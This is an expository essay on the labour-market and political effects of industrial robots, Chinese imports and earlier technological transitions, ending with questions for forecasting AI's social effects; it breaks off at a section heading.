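While Perez was waiting for a golden age, many American factory towns were struggling. Industrial robots and imports from China were both reducing factory work, and they hit some places much harder than others. Economists have used those differences to measure what happened to jobs and wages, whether the places recovered, and how people there voted.

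The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counts a machine as an industrial robot if it needs no operator and a firm can reprogram it for different tasks, such as welding, painting or packing. General Motors installed the first one in 1961. The United States still had only about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s, and had 1.4 by the late 2000s. The car industry used more robots than any other.

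### One more robot per thousand workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. Nobody records how many robots each area has, so they estimated exposure from the industries in which each area specialized:

Exposure of area c = the sum, over all industries i, of ℓ × R

Here ℓ is the share of the area's workers who were in industry i in 1970, before the robots were installed. R is the number of robots that industry i added per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, minus those it would have added just by growing. Suppose car makers add 60 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any. A town with a tenth of its workers in car making has an exposure of 6, and a town with a hundredth has an exposure of 0.6. In the real data, Detroit's exposure was about nine robots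 per thousand workers higher than that of West Palm Beach, Florida.

The figures for R come from Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, where factories were ahead of American ones in using robots. American figures could be misleading because a firm might buy robots when its sales are falling or when it is in a dispute with its union, and either problem could reduce employment by itself. Robot purchases in the five European countries should depend more on improvements in robots.

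| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | In the area, compared with other areas | In the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in private-sector jobs | −0.39 points | −0.2 points |
| Hourly wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs lost per robot | about 6 | 3.3 |

The national loss is smaller because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods and higher profits. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers over the period, so the estimate implies about 400,000 fewer jobs.

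Manufacturing accounted for about a third of the local fall in employment. The rest was in trades such as construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs had stopped looking for one. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no group of occupations in which local employment clearly grew, and no gain even for people with postgraduate degrees.

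### Are robots the cause?

The robot data are rough. About 30 percent of the robots have no recorded industry, and American figures by industry start only in 2004. Acemoglu and Restrepo filled the American gap in two different ways and got nearly the same answer. Exposed areas had more robot integrators, the companies that install and program the machines, which suggests that the measure tracks real robots. But the measure reflects typical robot adoption in an area's industries, and a particular car plant may have bought many more robots or none.

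The car industry poses a more serious problem. Its share of local employment explains 67 percent of the variation in exposure to robots, so other troubles in car towns could be mistaken for the effect of robots. When Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects separately, one robot per thousand workers in car making lowered employment by 0.46 points and one in other industries lowered it by 0.37, though the second estimate is less certain. Leaving out Detroit made little difference.

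Three pieces of evidence make it less likely that other causes explain the harm in these areas. Between 1970 and 1990, jobs and wages in the areas that later had many robots followed the same path as elsewhere. Within manufacturing, the industries that bought the most robots tended to have less growth in Chinese imports. Areas whose industries invested heavily in computers or other equipment did not lose jobs as a result, so the harm seems specific to machines that replace people.

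The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimate is about 30 percent smaller if the comparison does not account for the separate decline of textiles, paper and printing. Extending the period to 2014 makes the employment effect 40 percent smaller and the wage effect 40 percent larger, perhaps because falling wages gradually brought some jobs back.

The national figures also depend on a model of trade between areas, in which a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by 30 percent. An earlier version of *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) estimated losses of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points in employment and 0.25 to 0.5 percent in wages. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries across countries and found that robots raised productivity without reducing total employment, though less skilled workers' share of employment fell.

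### Who bore the change in Germany

Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States, and its social security records track workers from job to job. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the American method to 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014 and found no effect on total employment. Each robot eliminated about 1.7 factory jobs and added about 2 in services, mostly at firms that serve other firms, such as IT, cleaning and security companies.

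The records also show where each sector's 2014 workforce had been in 1994. The table gives the effect of one more robot per thousand workers, as a percentage of the sector's jobs in 1994.

| Position in 1994 | Factory jobs in 2014 | Service and other jobs in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| At the same plant | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| At another plant in the same sector | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| Not yet in the labour market | −0.25 | +0.57 |
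| In the other sector, same county | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| In another region | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Without a job | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Total | −0.47 | +0.72 |

Entrants account for just over half of the lost factory jobs and took most of the new service jobs. Incumbents in counties with more robots were more likely to stay at their original plant but less likely to find work at another factory, and on balance they account for about a sixth of the loss. People who had worked in factories in 1994 did not move into services in greater numbers. Total employment held steady because young people started out in different jobs. English bootmaking had adjusted in much the same way.

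In counties with more robots, the share of workers under 30 with a university degree rose, the share with an apprenticeship fell, and young people's jobs became less routine. Dauth and colleagues think the overall effect of robots on young people entering the workforce could be positive, but they did not measure these entrants' lifetime earnings.

For incumbents, the outcome depended on whether the plant kept them. About three-quarters of the additional employment at original plants was in a new occupation, often a better-paid one. Dauth and colleagues followed 720,562 factory workers aged 22 to 44 in 1994 for twenty years. They compared an industry a quarter of the way from the top in robot adoption with one a quarter of the way from the bottom. In the industry with more robots:

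- the average worker spent 171 more days at the original plant;
- total earnings over the twenty years were lower by 8.7 percent of one year's pay, which is too small to distinguish from zero;
- machine operators lost 41 percent of one year's pay.

Workers who had to leave their plants lost earnings and did not easily recover, much like other people who lose jobs to technology. These losses do not show up in the average because the workers who stayed gained.

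German employers had reasons to keep workers, since firing is expensive and works councils, which represent employees inside a firm, can bargain to prevent mass layoffs. In regions with above-average union membership, the effect of robots on whether workers stayed at the same plant was twice as large as elsewhere, and the loss of factory jobs was about a third as large. Unionized regions may differ in other ways, and the estimates for the two groups overlap.

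The German results are generally imprecise. Counties with similar industries tend to experience similar economic shocks, and when Dauth and colleagues allowed for this, the fall in factory jobs was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Factory employment had also been growing faster before 1994 in the counties that later had more robots. The finding of additional employment at original plants is more robust.

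Exports may explain part of the contrast between Germany and the United States. Germany's growth in services came from counties whose car plants had adopted robots, and those plants sold worldwide. Local services lost customers in American areas but seem to have gained them in German car towns.

### Workers whose next job disappeared

People can also be worse off because of a machine even if they keep their jobs. Petrova and colleagues measure this with career value, the lifetime earnings that a worker in a given occupation and place can expect, including the chance of moving to a better-paid occupation. They combined official wage data with more than 18 million American résumés, which show how often workers changed occupations, such as from factory worker to manager.

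Between 2000 and 2016, rising wages added about $16,100 to the average career value, while worsening chances of moving up reduced it by $12,500. Factory workers often moved into management or engineering in 2004, but noticeably less often by 2016.

In the United States, one more robot per thousand workers lowered local career values by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. Two-thirds of the loss came from lower wages and a third from fewer moves into better occupations. Workers with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most. Mid-career workers there thus seem to have lost more than entrants, whereas in Germany entrants accounted for most of the lost factory jobs.

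The two results measure different things, which may partly explain why they differ. The American estimate covers everyone in an area and predicts lifetime earnings from the moves people were making at the time. If those moves become easier later, the prediction will be too pessimistic. The résumés also came from job boards, where factory workers are probably scarcer than office workers. Even so, the result bears on the claim that displaced workers find comparable work, because counts of lost jobs do not include a foreman who never becomes a manager.

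### Why places did not recover

Economists once expected places to recover from such shocks within about ten years. Workers would leave for better jobs elsewhere, and low wages and cheap premises would attract new employers. Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Katz found in 1992 that American states had recovered mainly through migration. Later evidence shows much less migration and much longer slumps, a form of local hysteresis.

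In areas with more robots, population fell only about a quarter as much as employment did, though that estimate is uncertain. House prices and rents fell as well, which helps explain why people stayed. A laid-off worker with a mortgage may owe more than the house would sell for. A renter who moved to a city with more work would need a deposit and pay higher rent. Moving away from relatives can also mean losing their help with childcare or the use of a spare room.

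Employers also had reasons to avoid declining areas. Shops and builders depend on local customers, who had less money. Many other firms want to be near suppliers and skilled workers, who had gathered elsewhere. The economists Leo Feler and Mine Senses found that areas losing jobs to Chinese imports also collected less tax and cut public services, which makes a town less attractive to firms. Worse prospects also reduce building. Petrova and colleagues found that an area with career values one standard deviation higher issues about 23 percent more permits for new housing per person.

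Chinese imports provide the best evidence on how long such damage lasts. They are a trade shock and may damage places more than machines do, because a factory that closes under competition from cheap imports is lost to the town, while one that buys robots usually remains. But the data on imports are much better, since customs records show the value of each kind of good every year, and nobody counts robots so closely. The shock was also larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that it lowered the share of Americans in work by about 1 percentage point up to 2007, roughly 2.5 times the effect of robots.

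In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared commuting zones and attributed a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. Import growth levelled off around 2010, but in a 2021 article the same economists found that employment rates and incomes in the exposed areas were still depressed in 2019. Few people had left except immigrants and native-born adults aged 25 to 39. The damage was worst in areas with few graduates and a narrow range of industries.

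In 2025 the three economists, with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, published *Places versus People*, which follows individual workers and employers from 2000 to 2019. It changes the picture of recovery:

- After 2010 the number of jobs in the exposed areas more than recovered, although the share of people in work stayed low.
- The new jobs were in services such as health care, education, shops and restaurants, and most paid relatively little.
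- The people who took them were mainly young adults who had been below working age when the imports arrived, and immigrants starting their first American jobs.
- Few former factory workers moved into these jobs. Most stayed in the area and grew older without fully recovering their earnings.
- Both moving in and moving out became less common.

Employment recovered through cohort replacement, as in the hypothetical ropemakers' town. The evidence only partly supports the claim that later cohorts are no worse off, because entrants had jobs, but often low-paid ones.

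### New England after the mills

Modern welfare could explain the slump in the exposed areas by making it easier to stay put without work. New England's textile towns provide a test, because they had no unemployment insurance until 1935. *The Effect of Deindustrialization on Local Economies* (Choi, 2023) studies what happened there after southern mills, with cheaper labour and increasingly modern machinery, took over much of the trade in the 1920s. The textile industry employed more than 15 percent of New England's workers in 1920 and had lost about a fifth of its workforce by 1930. The Amoskeag mills in Manchester, New Hampshire, which had employed more than 15,000 people, had all closed by 1935.

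Choi compared towns by the share of their workers in textiles in 1900 and followed men from one census to the next. The populations of textile towns did not fall noticeably relative to those of other towns. A man whose town had a textile share 10 points higher was 2.2 percentage points less likely to have moved away in the decade to 1940. Homeowners were more likely to leave than renters, and owners without a mortgage more likely than those with one, so the cost of moving probably kept some people in place. More families shared a home with relatives.

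Most adult men kept working, but many switched to farming, which paid less. Some of this shift may reflect the Great Depression, when people across the country moved back to farms, although Choi allowed for the Depression's severity in each county.

Choi used trade directories to find towns where a large mill had closed in the 1920s. Children who were 11 to 14 when the mill closed were 3 percentage points more likely to finish eighth grade, since there was less paid work to leave school for. In 1940 their wages were about 5 percent lower than comparisons with older people in the same towns and with similar towns would predict. They were no more likely to have moved away. The extra schooling was a year or two at most, and the towns had few jobs that paid more for it.

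New manufacturing industries did not appear in most of New England until the 1980s, about sixty years after the mills began to close. Parts of Connecticut and Massachusetts did better, because they already had machinery and metalworking firms that won contracts during the Second World War. The long slump shows that people can stay in a declining place without generous welfare. It also lasted well beyond the forty years allowed for living standards to rise, but that limit applied to whole countries, and the United States as a whole grew richer over the same period.

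### Robots and votes

In the 2016 presidential election, Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by fewer than 80,000 votes in total. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen asked in *Political Machinery* (2018) whether robots had decided the result. They measured each area's exposure to robots in the years before the election, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo had done, and compared it with the change in the Republican vote since 2012. The Republican vote had risen more in areas with greater exposure, after allowing for trade, offshoring and other differences. By their estimate, all three states would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure had not increased over those years.

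Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi did a similar calculation for Chinese imports. They estimated that if imports had grown half as much, the same three states and North Carolina would have gone to Clinton. Both estimates can be right, because the election was so close that removing any one of several influences would have changed the winner. In Wisconsin, about four voters in a thousand switching from Trump to Clinton would have changed the state's result. The estimates are therefore weak evidence that either influence was large.

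Petrova and colleagues estimate an effect that does not depend on how close the states were. A fall of one standard deviation in an area's career values was associated with a Trump vote about 0.67 points higher than in areas that had voted similarly in 2012. To rule out purely local causes, they predicted each area's career values from pay and promotion in the same occupations in distant places. Their measure covers every cause of worsening careers, including robots, and they are cautious about whether worsening careers changed votes.

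Comparing areas can miss people who lose out in a place that is doing well overall, so Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's present job is a poor guide to their exposure to robots, because a man who would once have been a welder may now drive a van. The researchers instead used characteristics such as age and schooling to estimate the occupations each person would probably have had before robots came into use. They measured exposure by combining these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots.

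More exposed people were more likely to vote for the radical right. This held when Anelli and colleagues allowed for hostility to immigrants, cultural conservatism and exposure to trade. Some of these attitudes may result from losing out to machines, so allowing for them could hide part of the effect. The measure also estimates people's risk from their backgrounds, and a group with fewer prospects for other reasons might vote the same way.

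Aina Gallego and Thomas Kurer reviewed this research in 2022. They concluded that workers in routine jobs have been the main losers from recent technology and support populist parties disproportionately, while a large group of winners supports the status quo. They thought researchers understood much less about how a threat to workers' jobs affects their votes.

Economic loss alone does not determine which party gains. Autor and colleagues found in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020) that trade-exposed counties became more likely to elect conservative Republicans if they had a white majority, and liberal Democrats if white people were a minority.

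### Why voters blamed trade and immigration

Voters who turned to Trump or the European radical right were mostly offered limits on trade and immigration, whereas English farm labourers in 1830 had attacked the threshing machines themselves. This was partly because trade had eliminated more jobs in the United States than robots had. Immigration is harder to justify as a target, since a 2016 review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that it had little effect on the overall wages and employment of native-born Americans in the long run.

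Robots are also a less visible cause of job losses than trade. When a plant moves to Mexico or closes because of Chinese competition, people in town know why. In Germany, robots mostly reduced hiring, and a young person who never got a factory job could not point to a machine as the reason. The workers who kept their jobs often gained from the robots, so they and their unions had little reason to oppose automation.

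People also seem to blame foreigners more readily than technology. In an online survey, Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik (2020) gave Americans a story about layoffs and varied the cause among new technology, falling demand, bad management and moving production abroad. Respondents wanted more government action in most versions and heavily favoured trade protection over payments to the workers. Demand for protection was strongest when the work had gone to a developing country.

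Better information about automation may not change workers' political views. In three experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation threatened jobs. The workers believed it, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade stayed the same. However, survey experiments test the effect of only a few minutes of information, while politicians had spent years talking about trade and immigration. A party that campaigned against robots for as long might get a different response.

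The backlash led to tariffs, which Trump imposed on Chinese and other goods in 2018 and 2019. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck found that these did not raise employment in the protected industries, while retaliation by other countries reduced employment, mainly in farming. Voters in areas whose industries the tariffs protected nevertheless became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020. But the federal programme that helped workers who lost jobs to imports stopped accepting new applications in July 2022. Workers displaced by robots had never qualified for it.

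## What the cases share and where they differ

The table scores the seven transitions on the five claims. "Yes" means the evidence supports the claim, and "no" means the evidence contradicts it. A question mark means good evidence is missing, and "n/a" means the trade was too small to affect a whole country's living standards.

| Transition | Fear comes early and fades | Displaced workers find comparable work | Later cohorts are no worse off | Living standards rise within 40 years | Politics settles into reform | Years to recovery, where known |
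|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand spinning and weaving | No | No for weavers, ? for spinners | No | No on most wage series | Partly | Real wages: 70 to 80; women's work: over 50 |
| Bootmaking | ? | Yes for English men, no in the US | ? in England, no in the US | n/a | ? | American shoe jobs: about 20 |
| Electric power | Partly | Partly | ? | Yes | Partly | Factory wages: about 40 |
| Telephone operators | No | No | Nearly | n/a | No | Young women's jobs: under 10 |
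| Farm machines | No | ? | ? | ? | Partly | Coahoma County: no recovery after 50 |
| Computers | Partly | No | ? | Partly | Partly | Median man's pay: no rise in 37 |
| Industrial robots | No | Partly | Partly | ? | No | ? |

The only unqualified yes in the table is for electric power and living standards, and a labour shortage probably contributed to that result. Eight of the 35 entries are just question marks. Three of those are in the column on later cohorts, because it is hard to find people in the records who would have taken jobs that no longer existed.

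The evidence is mostly against the claim that displaced workers find comparable work. American shoemakers, telephone operators, American office and factory workers since the 1980s, and Germans who had to leave plants with robots all ended up worse off than similar workers. English bootmakers did better because most of them never lost their work.

Several scores depend on whom one counts. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, found that 85 of the 133 journal articles they examined did not define the term. They point out that if workers in one occupation lose their jobs to a machine, one economist can say that technological unemployment has occurred, meaning in that occupation, while another can say that it has not, meaning in the whole economy. Similarly, the same change to dial telephones was scored "no" for the operators and "nearly" for the next cohort.

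Averages can mislead in other transitions too. Research that Schneider and Vipond summarize found that average pay was 40 percent higher on steamships than on sailing ships. But steamships needed engineers and unskilled hands, and the number of jobs for able-bodied seamen and sailmakers fell.

### Speed, demand and geography

Retirement could account for the slow decline of English hand bootmaking, but not for the faster declines in American shoemaking and cotton picking. Handloom weaving shrank faster still, by nearly 11 percent a year between 1835 and 1845. The English bootmakers did well and the American shoemakers did not, as expected from how fast their trades declined. Nobody has traced enough weavers or pickers to extend the comparison to them.

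The rate of job loss that matters is the local one. The number of American telephone operators fell only slightly in the 1930s, but a city that switched to dial service lost most of its operator jobs overnight.

Speed can also matter for a whole economy. Esposito and Zhang built a model, meant for AI, in which a new technology immediately reduces the hours needed to make existing products, but firms take time to expand sales or launch new products. A sudden gain in efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent. The same gain spread over seven years cuts them by about a quarter of one percent, and hours recover after about seven years. If firms can expand instantly, total hours do not fall. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible for earlier technologies.

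The harm from a slow transition may fall on young people, so Vipond's thesis, *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, recommends creating new opportunities for them instead of concentrating on retraining displaced workers. Slow transitions are not always mild, however. British spinning took decades to mechanize, but little other work replaced the lost jobs.

Demand for labour was the clearest difference between mild and harsh outcomes with the same technology. Young women found other jobs after most telephone cutovers, but not in cities where the Depression was deepest. The cities had the same machine and similar workers, so comparing them is more convincing than comparing, say, telephones with cotton.

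Geography mattered because people moved less than jobs did. Typing jobs appeared in the same cities that had lost operators. The spinning mills, the Midlands boot factories and the northern car plants were often far from the people who needed work. Distance also protected some workers, such as American shoemakers whose customers were expensive for factories to reach.

MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) adds bargaining power to these conditions. It argues that technology raises wages only if it creates new tasks or new demand elsewhere, and only if workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. The German robot data fit this argument, since workers in strongly unionized regions were more likely to keep their jobs. So does the case of the Japanese silk weavers, whose pay rose far less than their output.

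### How far new skills lie from old ones

Even when new jobs appear in the right town at the right time, they help only people who can do them. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares how American men moved into the occupations that benefited from electricity and the assembly line in manufacturing after 1900, and from information and communications technology (ICT) after 1980. It rates an occupation as more exposed if more of its workers were in industries that used the technology heavily. The most exposed occupations included machinists and toolmakers in 1900, and scientists, instructors and managers in 1980. The study therefore measures who got into growing occupations, not what happened to people who lost jobs.

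| | Manufacturing, 1900–1940 | ICT, 1980–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in exposed occupations, relative to others | Rose strongly by 1920 | No clear rise until after 2000; half as large over the whole period |
| Relative pay | Manufacturing pay rose little, 1900–1930 | Rose quickly in the 1980s, then faded after 2000 |
| Employment growth among men under 30, compared with older men | 21 percent larger | 124 percent larger |

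Men over 30 moved into the growing occupations almost as readily as younger men after 1900, but hardly at all after 1980, when young people entering the workforce filled the new jobs.

Pay for scientists and managers rose about two decades before employment in those occupations did, which suggests that employers wanted more people and could not find them. If employers had not needed many more scientists and managers until about 2000 because computers spread slowly, pay would also have risen slowly.

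Adão and colleagues explain the contrast by skill specificity, meaning how much a worker's productivity differs between work that uses a new technology and other work. If specificity is weak, workers who are good at their old jobs will soon be good at the new ones. If it is strong, employers have to offer much higher pay to attract experienced workers, and may not attract them even then. *Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2025) gives the example of a craftsman who could adapt his manual skills to a factory machine, whereas few jobs in 1980 used the skills of a software developer.

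They measure specificity indirectly, through the tasks each occupation involves. Each occupation gets a score for manual, routine and cognitive work, and the distance between an old occupation and a new one is:

Task distance = the sum, over the three kinds of task, of x × ln(x / y)

Here x is the intensity of that kind of task in the old occupation and y its intensity in the new one. Two occupations with identical tasks have a distance of zero. Some invented scores show how it works:

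| Occupation | Manual | Routine | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmhand | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Machine operator | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Filing clerk | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Programmer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The distance from filing clerk to programmer is 0.63, about six times the 0.10 from farmhand to machine operator, even though clerks and programmers both work in offices.

In the real data, task distance from other occupations was greater for the occupations that gained from computers than for those that had gained from factory technology. Within the ICT period, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed to ICT grew by about 13 percent more over the forty years if its task distance was average, but by only about 5 percent more if its distance was one standard deviation greater. Pay rose faster in the more distant occupation.

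Some of these links are weak. The estimated link between ICT exposure and task distance is 0.144 with a standard error of 0.082, and the difference between 13 and 5 percent is about as uncertain. The researchers also lacked a comprehensive record of tasks in 1900, so they used late twentieth-century scores for both periods and assumed that the ranking of occupations had changed little.

Adão and colleagues then built a model in which older workers can switch jobs but only new entrants choose which skills to learn. In simplified form, for each generation:

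Shift into the new work = η × current pay advantage + ψ × pay advantage expected over a career

The first term applies to everyone, and η is small when skill specificity is strong. The second is fixed when a generation starts work, and ψ measures how readily young people train for better-paid jobs. The adjustment then runs as follows:

1. The technology raises demand for people who can work with it, and their pay rises.
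2. If η is near zero, experienced workers stay where they are, so the pay advantage becomes large and persists.
3. Young people expect to benefit from it for decades and train for the new work.
4. As older workers retire, employment in the new work grows and the pay advantage shrinks.

Setting η to zero reproduces the ICT pattern, and a larger value reproduces the manufacturing one. This checks whether the explanation is coherent but does not test it independently, because the researchers chose η to fit what they had seen. In the model, raising η from 0 to 3 reduces the welfare loss from the slow transition by a third, and when adjustment is slow, most of the gains go to people who have not yet started work.

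Adão and colleagues doubt that moving between jobs was easier in 1900, because a farmer who took a factory job often had to leave the countryside and had little insurance if the job failed, but they cannot rule it out. German survey data make it less likely that computers suited the young for reasons unrelated to skill, since older and younger workers in similarly exposed occupations used computers about equally.

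The theory fits some of the other cases. A telephone operator of 23 could become a typist at similar pay, while a bookkeeping clerk of 45 could not easily become an accountant. It fits the American shoemakers less well, because they could easily learn factory work, and many did, but for lower pay. Task distance measures how hard it is to learn a new job, but a machine can also hurt skilled people by creating jobs that need hardly any skill.

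### Whether fear followed job losses or recessions

Displacement and recessions each explain the timing of alarm about machines in some periods but not others. Alarm did not always peak when machines were replacing the most people, nor did it always peak when unemployment was highest.

In the journals Küsters and Schneider studied, articles mentioning technological unemployment peaked in the 1930s, rose slightly in the 1960s and 1970s, and increased again after 2010. The first two waves broadly match periods of high unemployment or worry about it. In *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now*, Shiller (2019) compares such alarms to epidemics because they grow while people pass the story on faster than others forget it, then fade, mutate and return. In a later book, Shiller writes that the story spread most easily during depressions.

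The worry of the 1920s, however, began in good times. US labor secretary James Davis gave a speech on workers displaced by machinery in 1927, when unemployment was 3.9 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016). The New Republic's *Labor Response to Machines* (1927) pointed out that factory employment had been falling while productivity rose, even before output slackened. The economist Sumner Slichter, who probably coined "technological unemployment" early in 1928, had noticed the same fall in factory and railway jobs.

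Politicians were slower to respond. *Chasing policies, chasing jobs, chasing automation* (Holmes, 2024) reviews Jerry Prout's history of the American debate. In the late 1920s Senator Robert Wagner proposed better unemployment statistics, a network of employment exchanges and a federal office to anticipate the effects of new technology, but Congress let the bills stall. President Herbert Hoover signed a measure to improve the count of the unemployed only after the crash of 1929.

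Some large displacements of workers have also caused little alarm. In 1982 American unemployment was close to 10 percent and computers were beginning to replace clerks, but Küsters and Schneider report no rise in articles about technological unemployment in the 1980s. Journal articles reflect what economists were discussing and may not capture public fear, but in this period neither job losses nor a recession revived the term.

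Visible job losses probably start the worry among people close to them, and high unemployment then spreads it. The present alarm is an exception to this pattern. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that Americans on average put their chance of losing their jobs within five years at 22 percent, higher than during the financial crisis of 2007–09, and attributes their pessimism to AI. None of this supports the idea that fear peaks early and fades as people get used to a technology.

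### Nuclear power, a technology that stalled

Histories of displacement leave out technologies that stalled, such as nuclear power in the United States. Its supporters once hoped for a thousand plants by 2000, but in the mid-1980s the country had 86, which supplied about 14 percent of its electricity. The number of reactors peaked at a little over 110 in 1990, as utilities finished plants they had begun earlier.

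Many people blame the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a reactor core partly melted. The dates of orders and cancellations suggest otherwise:

| Period | What utilities did |
|---|---|
| By September 1974 | Deferred 70 reactors they had ordered and cancelled nine |
| Four years before the accident | Cancelled 40 orders |
| After 1978 | Placed no new orders for decades |
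| From the accident to the mid-1980s | Cancelled another 61 orders |

The figures for 1974 come from the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, and those for the later cancellations come from The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*. Koomey similarly reports, in *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline*, that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

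In 1974 utilities were cutting back because inflation had made borrowing harder and they expected to sell less electricity. The plants were also becoming far more expensive. According to Blowhard Windbag (2011), a blog summarizing a *Forbes* article, 35 plants still unfinished at the start of 1984 cost six to eight times their original estimates, and construction times had doubled from 6 to 12 years. A blog is a weak source, but Time's *Four years after the big scare, nuclear power remains troubled* also describes severe cost overruns, along with poor workmanship and changing safety rules. Utilities abandoned 50 of the 182 plants for which they had construction permits, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The bumpy road to nuclear energy*.

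Public opinion on nuclear power changed later than plant orders did. The Wilson Quarterly cites a Cambridge poll taken just before the Three Mile Island accident, in which 53 percent approved of building more plants and 29 percent did not. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* found that the longer-term reaction was relatively mild, and that supporters still outnumbered opponents, though by a narrower margin. By the mid-1980s about 60 percent opposed new plants, although 54 percent still wanted the country to use nuclear energy.

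Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the American fleet. Devanney, in *The Anti-Nukes Scuppered Nuclear*, replies that costs had made new plants uneconomic by 1975, before organized protest had much force. Devanney explains the lack of new orders better, since utilities had stopped placing them before the accident. Poberejsky and Gex may still be right that the accident prevented a revival, and the accident probably contributed to some of the 61 later cancellations.

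Fear could also have stopped nuclear plants by raising their cost. The Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment* blames overregulation, and regulators were partly responding to public worry. Cooper, in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*, regards the tension between safety and cost as the central problem of the industry's history. If worried voters demand safer plants, and safer plants cost more, it makes little sense to ask whether fear or cost stopped construction. Some of the extra spending did make plants safer, so mistaken fear does not account for all of it.

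Regulation doesn't fully explain the costs either. Among the 35 plants, the McGuire 2 unit in North Carolina cost $932 per kilowatt and the Shoreham plant on Long Island cost $5,192, though both were subject to the same federal rules. Better management at McGuire probably accounts for some of the gap. Shoreham also faced strong local opposition, and it never sold power commercially because the county refused to take part in an evacuation plan.

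The claim about fear would fit nuclear power badly, because opposition grew as plants spread. The claims about workers could hardly be tested on it, because a technology that stalls displaces few workers for economists to study. Fear can also delay a technology without stopping it. Schneider and Vipond retell the story that Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for his knitting frame of 1589 because it would turn her subjects into beggars. English knitters had used such frames for generations by the time of the Luddites.

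### What seven cases can prove

Even if a claim had held in all seven transitions, and the transitions were independent of one another, it could still fail about a third of the time. A claim that fails in a share f of all transitions has a (1 − f)⁷ chance of holding in seven out of seven, and that chance falls to 5 percent when f is about 0.35.

The cases are also linked. Electric power, the dial telephone and the tractor spread through the United States in the same decades and were all affected by the Depression. Many families displaced from cotton farming moved to cities that were losing factory work, and computers and robots affected many of the same American factories. Most of the evidence comes from Britain and the United States, both of which became much richer over the period. If the seven cases amount to only three independent ones, three successes would be compatible with a failure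 rate of about 63 percent.

One clear exception refutes the claim that every transition follows the same sequence, and the table contains many. But the share of "no" entries is not a fair estimate of how often transitions go badly, because of how the cases came to be studied.

Researchers studied bootmakers and telephone operators partly because their records are unusually good. Economists studying automation also have reason to choose jobs that machines nearly eliminated. Schneider and Vipond note that sailing ships and water power survived for decades beside steam, and gradual changes like these attract fewer studies of lost jobs. These cases may therefore show harsher effects than a typical adopted technology had, even though they omit every technology that was stopped by fear or cost.

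There are also too few cases to separate the possible explanations. Even if speed, demand, geography and skill distance were each simply favourable or unfavourable, they would form 16 combinations, and seven transitions could cover fewer than half of them. Comparisons within one transition are better evidence because they hold the technology constant. They support the effects of local demand and distance from factories more strongly than any comparison between transitions such as cotton and computers. The evidence on skill specificity comes mainly from comparing two periods.

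The size of past changes also limits their use as a guide. Schneider and Vipond suggest that the First Industrial Revolution may have displaced workers on a scale unmatched since. If so, it could be the only precedent for a very large change. They give the example of an economist in 1750 who, even with excellent recent data and modern statistical methods, could not have predicted the following century.

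## Forecasting how societies will respond to AI

"People will fear AI, then adapt, then flourish" is several forecasts in one, and in earlier transitions the parts often came apart. English bootmakers kept their work while young men stopped entering the trade. When American cities switched to dial telephones, the operators lost out, but most of the young women who came after them did not. A forecaster can ask about the parts separately:

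| Question | What to measure | Useful precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses work? | Hiring and layoffs, by age and occupation | English bootmakers, telephone operators |
| For how long? | The same people's earnings ten or twenty years later, compared with those of similar workers | American shoemakers, Swedes in declining occupations |
| Do entrants recover? | Pay at 30 or 35 of people who would have joined the trade | Young women after the dial cutovers |
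| When does politics react, and whom does it help? | Laws passed, and who receives the money | Cotton payments, the 1962 retraining law |

Each forecast needs its own deadline. Hiring figures are available within months, but finding out what a 22-year-old will earn at 35 takes thirteen years.

Separating the forecasts also guards against overconfidence. If a forecaster thinks a good outcome is 80 percent likely on each of the four questions, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. A strong economy would make several of the good outcomes more likely, so the chance of all four is probably higher, but it cannot exceed 80 percent.

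### A queue for new work

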